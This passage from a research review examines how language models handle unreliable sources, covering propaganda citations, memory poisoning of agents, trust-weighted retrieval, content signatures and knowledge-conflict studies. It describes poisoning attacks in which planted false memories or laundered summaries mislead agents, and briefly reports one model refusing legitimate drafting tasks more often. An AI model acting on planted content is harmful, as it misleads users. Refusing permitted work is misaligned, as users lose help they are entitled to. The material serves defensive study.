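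Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one came from prompts about narrow details that closely matched the network's own stories. None came from the three prompts about false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover.

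They also criticise NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own evidence is also limited, because each prompt ran 32 times, so the 416 answers are far from independent, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Chatbots often handled the source badly even when they didn't support the claim, and about a third of those answers presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports".

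The two explanations are compatible, because a propaganda network can write about things that nobody else covers. But if the volume of articles had broadly changed what the models learned, Pravda sites should have turned up on broad questions too. Their appearance only on narrow questions favours data voids as the explanation.

Siskind (2026) reports in *AI-Amplified Narratives* that Claude cited Pravda when asked a neutral question about casualties in the Ukraine war, even though the subject is very well covered. No Pravda site appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question. Siskind also cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. A model may therefore face a data void on subjects where a person would find plenty to read.

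Of Siskind's neutral questions about the war, 20% led to a citation of Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency, but the set had only 20 questions. Siskind works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Russia. The memo's headline figure of 57% for "state-aligned propaganda" includes every citation of Al Jazeera.

### Blocking the carriers

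Tests from 2026 also suggest that coverage matters. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of search results.

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, asked language models about subjects that mainstream news hadn't covered. According to its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

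GDI gave Claude a list of 191 known propaganda sites to exclude. Those sites then appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the result makes sense if other sites had repeated the same claims.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a much better result, in which two of the company's datasets "completely eliminated" false claims from the answers. NewsGuard sells this data and ran the test itself, on a set of Russian false claims. A filter built from known false claims can catch those claims when they appear on an unfamiliar site, but it can't catch new ones.

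A list of sites also goes out of date. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. According to that summary, leaked Russian documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. The operators reportedly built at least three such sites for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them.

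### An agent's memory as an intermediary

Many AI agents save notes between sessions, and a saved note is another copy. Suppose an agent reads the forum post about Ostrey Bridge and writes down "closes to lorries on 11 May". When it retrieves the note a week later, it may have no way to tell that the claim came from a forum.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how false statements in such a memory affect answers to 120 questions about long chat histories. The test added three false memories for each question, which together made up about 1.2% of the stored text. They were ordinary sentences with a wrong fact and contained no commands. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that detected most hidden instructions in web content let all 360 false memories through, because nothing in their wording marked them as false.

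The system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, also gives each memory a trust level based on how it arrived. The user's own messages count as internal, with a trust value of 0.7, and web pages count as untrusted, with a value of 0. When the agent searches its memory, the ranking score is

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust + smaller terms

An internal memory therefore starts 0.105 points ahead (0.15 × 0.7). An untrusted memory can make up this gap if it is 0.175 more similar to the question. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the trust term made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45.

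| What the untrusted memories contained | Accuracy with no trust term | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false statements | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False statements and much harmless text | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The evidence needed for the answers | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The higher weight helped against false memories by excluding nearly everything untrusted. When the correct evidence had come from an untrusted channel, the agent retrieved none of it for any of the 120 questions, though in most of these cases it declined to answer instead of inventing something. The 70% figure overstates the benefit, because the harmless text in that test never contained an answer, so excluding it only removed distractions.

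Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the agent retrieves while reserving some places for them, but hasn't tested this. This seems sensible for web search too, where the only page with the answer may have a low credibility label or none.

The experiment assumed that the trust levels were correct. Karunanidhi cites Louck, who questions this assumption because an attacker can get the agent to summarise an untrusted page and store the summary as its own. The remedy is to label text with its origin when the agent first reads it and keep the label through every later summary.

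Few systems keep such complete records. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to final answer. They distinguish what influenced an agent's decision from what supports it. A log may prove that the agent read the forum post before it chose a route, but the post could still be poor evidence for that choice.

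### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can keep a record of origin attached to content. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. The standard's signed records are called content credentials.

A camera, editing program or publisher computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the hash together with statements about who made the file, when, and with what tools. Anyone can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file, and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true or rule out a misleading caption on a genuine photograph.

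Signatures would help most against impersonation. The people who cloned the Ukrainian news site described earlier could copy its design, but they couldn't sign a new false article with the outlet's key. However, readers would notice the missing signature only if the real outlet signed everything it published.

Images also lose their credentials easily. Many social media platforms compress or resize images on upload, which can strip out the attached record, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it either. Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence against a file. Publishers can add an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, but the platform or reader then has to look it up.

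Text is a harder case because most copying changes the words. A signature on the roads agency's notice covers only its exact wording, so it doesn't cover the newspaper's article in the chain at the start of this section, which is a new text. The newspaper could sign its own article, and the syndicated copy could keep that signature if the second outlet changed nothing. The rewrite, translation, social media post and summary would all invalidate it.

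C2PA lets a publisher list the files it used as ingredients, so the newspaper could include a signed link to the notice. The link would make the origin much easier to find, but it would show only that the newspaper used the notice, not that it reported the date correctly. Wang and colleagues describe the same distinction between influence and support.

### Tracing a claim by searching

Without signatures, a model can still try to trace a claim to its origin by following links, looking for the earliest version and checking whether the pages that agree all name the same origin. It should then count pages that share an origin as one source.

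Current models sometimes do this well. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude reported that every account it had found came from Russian state media citing the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. For this question, that is more useful than a label on each page, because it shows that the reports share a single source with an obvious motive. Mistral was much less consistent, and its answers over eight attempts ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

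Tracing a claim can also lead to a false origin. NPR describes how Meta AI answered a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had never published one. The claim came from a video that impersonated *Le Point* and that pro-Russian sites then spread. A credibility label for the magazine would have made the answer look more reliable. Searching the magazine's website for the report could have exposed the mistake.

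## Checking documents against the model's own knowledge

When a page's source can't be established, a model can check the page against its own knowledge. It answers the question without the document, estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and follows the document only if the document seems more likely to be right. Tests since 2023 have found that models do this poorly by default, often abandoning right answers for wrong ones, although a short instruction helps considerably. The hardest part is measuring how confident the model should be in its own answer.

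### The case for using internal knowledge

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should use its own knowledge and reasoning to corroborate a document instead of relying solely on source metadata. They point out that many online sources are anonymous and that information often passes through several intermediaries before it reaches the page that a search returns. They say these problems weaken methods such as credibility-aware generation and Schlichtkrull's background checks.

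In the odds rule, the model's knowledge supplies the prior. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at its current level of confidence, and a document contradicts its answer. If there are only two possible answers, the document's claim starts with a probability of 0.1. As in the bridge example, one source with r = 0.8 raises that probability only to about 0.31 (odds of 4 to 9). The model should keep its own answer but lower its confidence from 0.90 to 0.69. A second independent source of the same quality would raise the claim's probability to 0.64, and the model should then switch. With ten equally likely alternatives to the model's answer, the first document would give 0.29 instead of 0.31, so assuming only two answers makes little difference here.

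A firm prior also makes it less important to know who the source is, as these posterior probabilities show:

| Prior probability of the document's claim | Source right 60% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.01 before reading a document, the claim is probably false whichever source makes it. At 0.20, the answer depends on the quality of the source. At 0.50, the model's knowledge favors neither answer, so the judgment depends entirely on the source. Internal knowledge can therefore replace credibility metadata only when the model's initial probability is close to 0 or 1 and is well founded.

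### Early findings on when models give way

Before 2023, researchers had found that language models tended to keep their own answers when a document contradicted them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, attributed much of this to clumsy test material. Earlier tests swapped one name for another, which produced incoherent passages, such as one that made London the capital of the United States and the home of the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage supporting the contrary answer.

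The researchers first asked each model a question without documents and had it explain its answer. They dropped the question if the model changed its answer when given its own explanation, so the remaining answers were fairly stable. The table shows how often two models chose these answers over the contrary ones on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other entities.

| Passages in the input | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
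|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for and two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for and one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for and one against | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for the model's own side a confirmation bias. That seems a little harsh for the balanced case, because a model should rely on its prior when the evidence on both sides is equal. The jump from 8.9% to 50.3% is harder to defend, because the extra passage was an explanation the model had written itself and so contained no new evidence.

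Keeping an answer wasn't always good, either, because GPT-4 was right on only 50.8% of the PopQA questions without documents. It kept its answers most often on questions about popular subjects, about 80% of the time in the most popular group. The order of the passages, though irrelevant, also affected some models. Putting the contrary passage first instead of second raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept its answer from 33% to 83%, while GPT-4's rate changed by less than two points.

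A test that contains only false documents can't distinguish a model that judges documents well from one that always keeps its own answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore includes cases where the document is right and the model is wrong. It pairs each of 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places with a document containing the answer, then alters the answer in the document by different amounts.

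| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right | Kept its own answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models followed incorrect documents far more often than they rejected correct ones. The standard prompt encouraged this by instructing them to answer the question using the retrieved text. A looser prompt, asking for reasonable judgement based on the model's own knowledge, made GPT-4 less likely to follow the document.

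The size of an error affected whether the model accepted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but answered 20 mg when the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. Checking against internal knowledge works best on extreme errors, which a careful reader might catch anyway.

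The models' confidence affected whether they followed the document less than it should have. In *ClashEval*, models followed the document less often when their original answer was more probable, but even the steepest trend was only a 4.5-point drop for every 10-point rise in probability. At that rate, a rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.99 makes a model about 22 points less likely to follow the document. Under the odds rule, with a source that is right 80% of the time, the same rise lowers the probability that the document is right from 0.80 to 0.04.

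### Comparing confidence by reasoning or by rule

Huang and colleagues compare two families of methods for getting a model to answer correctly whether the document it is given is right or wrong. They call this behaviour situated faithfulness.

In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model itself weighs what it knows against the document. In the short version, the model receives a warning that the document may not be trustworthy and a request for the best answer. In the long version, the model gives one answer from memory and another from the document. It then explains how it reached the answer from memory, checks the document against the facts in that explanation, and chooses an answer.

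In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model produces one answer from its own knowledge and another from the document, and a program chooses between them. One rule keeps the model's own answer if its probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. Another takes whichever answer has the higher probability. A third prompts the model to label its own answer correct or incorrect, and uses the document's answer if the label is "incorrect".

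One of their examples is the question "Richard Daley was mayor of which city for 21 years?" Llama 3 8B correctly answers Chicago from memory, but the document gives Philadelphia. To use invented figures, suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.85 without the document and Philadelphia a probability of 0.97 after reading it. The threshold rule keeps Chicago because 0.85 is above 0.5, while the comparison rule picks Philadelphia because 0.97 is higher than 0.85. But the 0.85 reflects how well the model remembers a fact, and the 0.97 mostly reflects how easy it is to find an answer in a text.

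Llama 3 got the question wrong when it reasoned in words. It recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, a span of 21 years, which was enough to answer the question. It then wrote that it had no information about a Richard Daley who was mayor elsewhere, treated the document's detail about Philadelphia's history and landmarks as evidence that the author knew the city, and answered Philadelphia. The historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study made the same kind of mistake when they judged an article by its references.

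### Results by model size

Huang and colleagues tested each question once with a true document and once with a false one, then averaged the two accuracies to get a score. A model that always follows the document scores about 50, and one that always ignores it scores its accuracy from memory. A model's highest possible score is halfway between its accuracy from memory and 100, because a false document can't help with a question the model can't answer from memory.

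These are the averages over six sets of questions:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the document | 47.4 | 59.0 | 70.8 |
| Answer from the document as usual | 51.0 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Take the more probable answer | 53.5 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| Keep the model's answer above a threshold | 58.7 | 66.9 | 74.3 |
| Best reasoning prompt | 55.7 | 69.5 | 78.1 |
| Highest possible score | 73.7 | 79.5 | 85.4 |

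The two larger models did best by reasoning, while the small one, Llama, did best with the threshold rule. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, and the Daley example fits that explanation. GPT-4o did much worse with ordinary retrieval than with no documents.

That last result depends on half the documents being false, which is far more than most searches return. The separate accuracies make it possible to work out what would happen with fewer. Averaged over the six sets, GPT-4o mini did as follows:

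| Prompt | True document | False document | If one document in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 10.1% | 85.0% |
| Short warning | 91.6% | 46.2% | 87.1% |
| Long comparison | 87.1% | 51.9% | 83.5% |

When 10% of documents are false, the long comparison does worse than the ordinary prompt, because the model too often reasons its way into rejecting a true document. It does better only when more than about 13% are false. The short warning beats the ordinary prompt above roughly 5%, so it is the better default for an ordinary search.

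Part of the short warning's effect comes from placing the question before the document in the prompt. In a separate trial with false documents, this order alone raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia questions from 33% to 48%, probably because the model had already begun to work out an answer from memory when it reached the document.

Software wrote or altered the false documents in five of the sets, so they may not resemble real mistakes. To test real ones, Huang and colleagues collected 226 Reddit posts with factual errors and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 12.5% after reading the erroneous posts with an ordinary prompt. With the short warning, it answered 79.0% correctly. The choice of posts may have made this recovery easier. GPT-4o picked them by judging which claims might be wrong, so the set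 favours errors that a related model can recognise.

### Training a model to choose a side

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to reason better about conflicts. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other.

1. The model answers a question from memory, and a program compares the answer with the correct one.
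2. If the model was wrong, it receives a true document. The program tells it that the document is right and asks it to explain why. This explanation becomes the preferred text.
3. The program then lies to the model, telling it that the document is wrong and its own answer right, and asks for an explanation again. This becomes the rejected text.
4. If the model was right in step 1, the preferred explanation is the one that defends its own answer.
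5. Training raises the probability of the preferred explanations.

The model's average score with the long comparison rose from 53.5 to 62.4. After training, it rejected the document about Daley and answered Chicago. Training on final answers without explanations was much less effective. GPT-4o's explanations were also mostly worse than the small model's own, probably because they drew on facts that the small model didn't have.

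The trained model's gain looks smaller beside simpler methods. With a threshold chosen using some example questions, the rule-based method scored 60.6, within two points of the trained model. On the two sets of questions that were absent from training, the trained model scored 49.7 and 49.8, about what it would get by believing every document. Both scores were still higher than those of the untrained long comparison.

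### Writing the model's knowledge into the input

A real search returns several documents, and some may agree with what the model remembers while others contradict it. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 questions through Google and kept ten passages for each. About 70% of the passages didn't contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from memory conflicted with its answer from the passages in 19.2% of cases. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer from the passages was right in the other 52.6%.

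A model that always followed the passages would make avoidable errors on about 9% of all the questions, and one that always followed its memory would do so on about 10%. These rates are more realistic than those from a test in which half the documents are false, and a model could still gain a lot by choosing well between the passages and its memory.

Astute RAG has the model write out what it knows as another passage. It needs no training and works with models available only through a paid service.

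1. The model writes down what it knows about the question without seeing any documents. The prompt asks for accurate, relevant text with nothing made up, sets a maximum number of passages, and allows the model to write none.
2. The program adds these passages to the retrieved ones and marks each as internal or external.
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. It can repeat this step to refine the groups.
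4. The model proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the factors the model considers in the last step of Astute RAG: the type of source, agreement between sources, how often a claim appears, how thorough the information is and the model's own confidence. In tests with Gemini and Claude, Astute RAG beat earlier methods for handling bad retrieval. When every retrieved passage was unhelpful, it was the only method at least as accurate as the models without retrieval.

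Step 2 of Astute RAG records only whether a passage came from the model or from outside, so the method treats a government notice and a forum post alike unless their text shows the difference. A developer could easily add the domain or a credibility label at that step.

The model's knowledge may also count twice, once as a passage and again when the model judges the groups. If a model is 90% sure of its answer, counting that belief twice turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. The probability that a contrary document with r = 0.8 is correct then falls from 0.31 to about 0.05. The experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which a model's own explanation made it much more likely to keep its answer, suggests that such double counting can happen. Marking the passage as internal may reduce this risk.

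### Measuring how sure a model is

All of these methods need some measure of the model's confidence, which developers can get in three main ways. They can read the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is.

*Token probability* takes the least computation, although not every commercial service provides it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) It often overstates the chance that an answer is right. Across the ClashEval questions, Llama 3's answers had an average probability of 0.73, but only 23% were right. GPT-4o's averaged 0.68, and 47% were right. Suppose a developer used 0.73 as the chance that Llama's answer was right, and a document with r = 0.8 contradicted that answer. In a choice between the two answers, the odds rule would give the document's answer a probability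 of 0.60. The correct figure, based on Llama's 23% accuracy, is 0.93.

Token probability can still be useful for ranking. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without the document by taking the more probable one, which raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers read from a document nearly always have high probabilities, so they then compared each probability's percentile among answers of the same kind. This raised accuracy to 75.4%, but the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Huang and colleagues point out that percentiles can mislead. If a model's memory is excellent and half the documents are wrong, even one of its less confident answers from memory may be more likely to be correct than the most confident answer from a document.

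*Repeated sampling*, also called self-consistency, uses the share of repeated answers that agree. It takes many times as much computation as token probability but did no better on Llama 3 8B, scoring 55.7 against 58.7 with a fixed threshold and almost the same with tuned thresholds.

*Stated confidence* is easy to obtain from any model. Asking GPT-4o whether its own answer was correct worked nearly as well as the threshold rule (72.6 against 74.3). This method was less reliable on the small model, Llama 3 8B, and training didn't fix it. After the model was trained to evaluate its answers on some question sets, the share of its correct answers that it labelled as correct on another set, ClashEval, fell from 57% to 12%.

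An accurate average isn't enough for any of these measures. If a model is right on half of a set of questions and reports 50% confidence on every one, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to keep. A better test is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate was between 72% and 86%, depending on the question set, when it answered from memory, and between 42% and 64% when it answered from documents.

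GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers therefore tracked their correctness fairly well, but its confidence in an answer from a document was a poor guide to whether the document was true. This is a reason to base the decision on the model's own answer, as the threshold rule does, and to keep looking for outside information about the document, such as its source or a published fact-check.

### Consistent answers that give way

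A model can answer a question correctly every time and still get it wrong after seeing other AI agents agree on a wrong answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested this with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the model was shown a conversation in which several other agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

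Asking a model the same question 30 times measures how consistently it produces an answer, not how much of its other knowledge supports that answer. Agreement among the 30 responses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent sources.

Xu and colleagues propose to measure that support by asking about related facts. One of their questions is which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the answer is Marcelo Viana. A model that knows Viana's career should also be able to answer other questions about it. They call the resulting score neighbour-consistency belief (NCB):

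NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. Suppose the model always gets the main question right. If it gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 90% of the time, its NCB is 0.93. If the last figure is 20% instead, the NCB falls to 0.56. If the model always gets one of the related questions wrong, the NCB is zero.

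The researchers built a set of 2,000 facts, with about eight related questions for each. Among the facts that a model answered with perfect consistency, they compared the 35% with the highest NCB to the 35% with the lowest. They tested the model on both groups while showing it either wrong answers from other agents or misleading text attributed to a source. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the model saw other agents' wrong answers.

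| Model | Low NCB | High NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

NCB therefore carries information that repeated sampling misses, but it is far from a guarantee. Accuracy also fell much less than in the first experiment. Even when all the other agents agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen3 was about 62% accurate on low-NCB facts and 81% on high-NCB ones, so the 33.8% figure is closer to a worst case than to typical behaviour. Accuracy was noticeably higher when one agent gave the right answer. Misleading text did more damage when it was attributed to a more authoritative source, so a forged label can undermine this check too.

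NCB may partly measure how well known a fact is. High-scoring facts tended to be easier and had a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for low-scoring ones. A developer might get some of the same benefit more easily by treating answers about obscure subjects as less certain. Calculating NCB also requires the correct answers to related questions, which a search assistant won't have for a new query. The assistant could generate related questions and check its answers for contradictions, but the study didn't test that.

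Extra reasoning had mixed effects. Asking ordinary models to think step by step often made them easier to mislead. On high-NCB facts, misleading sources lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 14.6% without step-by-step prompting and by 33.9% with it. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually helped, and reduced the drop on the same facts to 9.8%. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was somewhat more robust, but it also declined to answer more often on low-NCB facts, and the accuracy figures exclude refusals. The gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts did not clearly narrow in larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters.

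Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more resistant to pressure. They taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5, then trained it to give the same answer whether or not other text came before the question. When pressured towards a wrong answer, it answered correctly 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training. The tests never pressured it towards a correct one, so they favor a model that never changes its answer. The researchers acknowledge that the same training could protect a false belief from correction.

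### How recent models handle conflicts

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 advanced questions in health, economics and psychology. Every model could answer each question correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. The researchers also used two older collections of false documents.

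The models mostly adopted the document's answer, except in one of the older collections, where the claims were obviously absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. About a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The models were least likely to mention the conflict on the psychology questions, where the documents also misled them most.

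These results leave some doubt about whether the models believed the documents. Someone who supplies a document with a question may want to know what the document says, and the models had no system prompt indicating otherwise. But a good answer could give the document's version and also point out the problem, and most answers did not.

A second experiment gave the models a clearer purpose for using the documents, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the others. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, particularly when the text was for official use, but was less likely to point out the conflict when it did the task. Three of the five models did the task about as often for official use as for private use.

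The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-4o had shown the same weakness in 2024, when it rejected an incorrect dose of 300 mg but accepted one of 45 mg. Better models seem to have learned more facts without becoming much more likely to flag a well-written error.

All five models were much more likely to keep their own answer when they mentioned the conflict. Mentioning it may help a model keep its answer, or a model may do both when it knows a fact well, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A developer could test this by requiring the model to state any conflict before it answers. Gemini and the two open-weight models already noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Many chat services hide that reasoning by default, so the user sees an answer from the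 document and no sign that the model had a reason to doubt it.

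## Where the model's own knowledge fails as a check

A model's own knowledge is out of date on recent events and patchy on obscure subjects, and those are two of the main reasons to search. It can also match a false page because the training data contained the same falsehood. A model that discounts every document that contradicts its knowledge can't use documents to correct its errors.

### Events after training

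A language model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. If a fact changes after that, the model's memory becomes wrong but its confidence stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a woman running a company at the cutoff, a year ago, and one chief executive in eight leaves each year. The probability that she still runs it is then about 0.87. If a page with r = 0.8 reports that she has left, the odds rule gives that report a probability of 0.38, and a second independent page with the same r raises it to 0.71. If the model still used its original 99%, these probabilities would be 0.04 and 0.14, and it would reject the report even if it were true.

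In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and drug labels. In one task, the models judged claims that contained either the old value or the new one. Without search, the seven set-ups were right 46–58% of the time when they gave a verdict. Accepting every claim would score about 50%, so the models' own knowledge barely helped. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

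Even with search, the models sometimes gave outdated answers. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A credibility label would probably have made this error worse, because a company's site is normally the best authority on who runs it.

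With OpenAI's search tool, Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches and relied on snippets, the short extracts shown with each result. In a second test, all seven set-ups got the same ten results for each fact. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For the open-weight models, the figures on sports facts were 20.2% and 2.1%. Skipping the pages may not explain the whole gap, because the model that skipped them most often, Qwen3 8B, was also the smallest.

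The models also rejected true claims. When Walters and colleagues matched prompts across the two tests, 568 of 2,640 answers in the second test (about 22%) were wrong rejections. The rate was 45% on prompts where Luna had made the same mistake in the first test and 18% on the others. Luna took part in both tests, which may explain some of the overlap, but the models seem to make mistakes on the same claims, so a second model's answer is only a partial check.

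The researchers also examined three open-weight models to see why they might keep an old answer when the prompt contains the new one. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts the state at each of a model's layers into scores for possible next words. Each prompt listed facts about a player, including a former club, then gave the player's current Wikipedia page and stopped just before the name of the club. When Qwen3 8B failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club rose in the ranking first and stayed above the new one.

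In these failures, the page still raised the new club's score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in the successful cases, or not at all. However, the prompt itself stated the old club, so the test doesn't separate what a model learned in training from what was in the prompt. The test also had only 9 to 34 failures per model.

Much of this comes from models failing to read the evidence, and developers can reduce this. When the player's Wikipedia page was in the prompt, Gemma accepted none of 50 outdated claims, down from 14 when it had to find the page in search results. The figure for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, and for Qwen3 8B from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Qwen accepted even fewer, 1 of 50, when it had no evidence. Every claim in this test was false, though, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

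### Judging new claims by how plausible they sound

A model that doesn't know whether a recent claim is true can still judge whether it is plausible. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, studied this with events after the tested models' cutoffs. Four language models wrote 10,794 supposedly misleading stories about elections, health and other subjects, and a judge model kept the 8,201 that seemed credible and worth sharing. Three models then rated these stories and genuine public information on a seven-point scale, and rated the genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher. In a separate comparison between credible news and claims that fact-checkers had found false, the gap was more than 2 points.

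Two people checked 150 of the stories and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. They agreed on which stories were problematic but often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, so the exact split is uncertain. A small gap in the ratings is reasonable when most of the items on both sides are true, so it doesn't show that the models can't detect new falsehoods.

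Kanaan and colleagues therefore built a separate set of 196 deliberately false notices and asked models to act on them in simulated tasks. Of these, 117 gave false schedules, locations or procedures, which a model can't know are false. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every notice that asked for passwords or payments. But it acted on 48% of the notices about logistics, even though it had rated their credibility at only 1.7 out of 7 on average. The four open-weight models acted on 93–99% of them. The models apparently relied more on whether the action looked risky than on whether they believed the notice.

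### Facts that few pages mention

Models learn a fact better the more often their training text repeats it, so they know least about subjects that few pages mention. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured this with PopQA, using Wikipedia page views to estimate each subject's popularity. GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions, only slightly more than the 15–16% that much smaller models got right. A small model with a retrieved passage beat GPT-3 on these questions. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse because the passage misled them.

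Models now store many more facts, but they still have trouble recalling rare ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It treated a model's ability to complete a fact in its original passage as a sign that the model had stored it, and measured recall by asking questions about the fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 83% and 96%.

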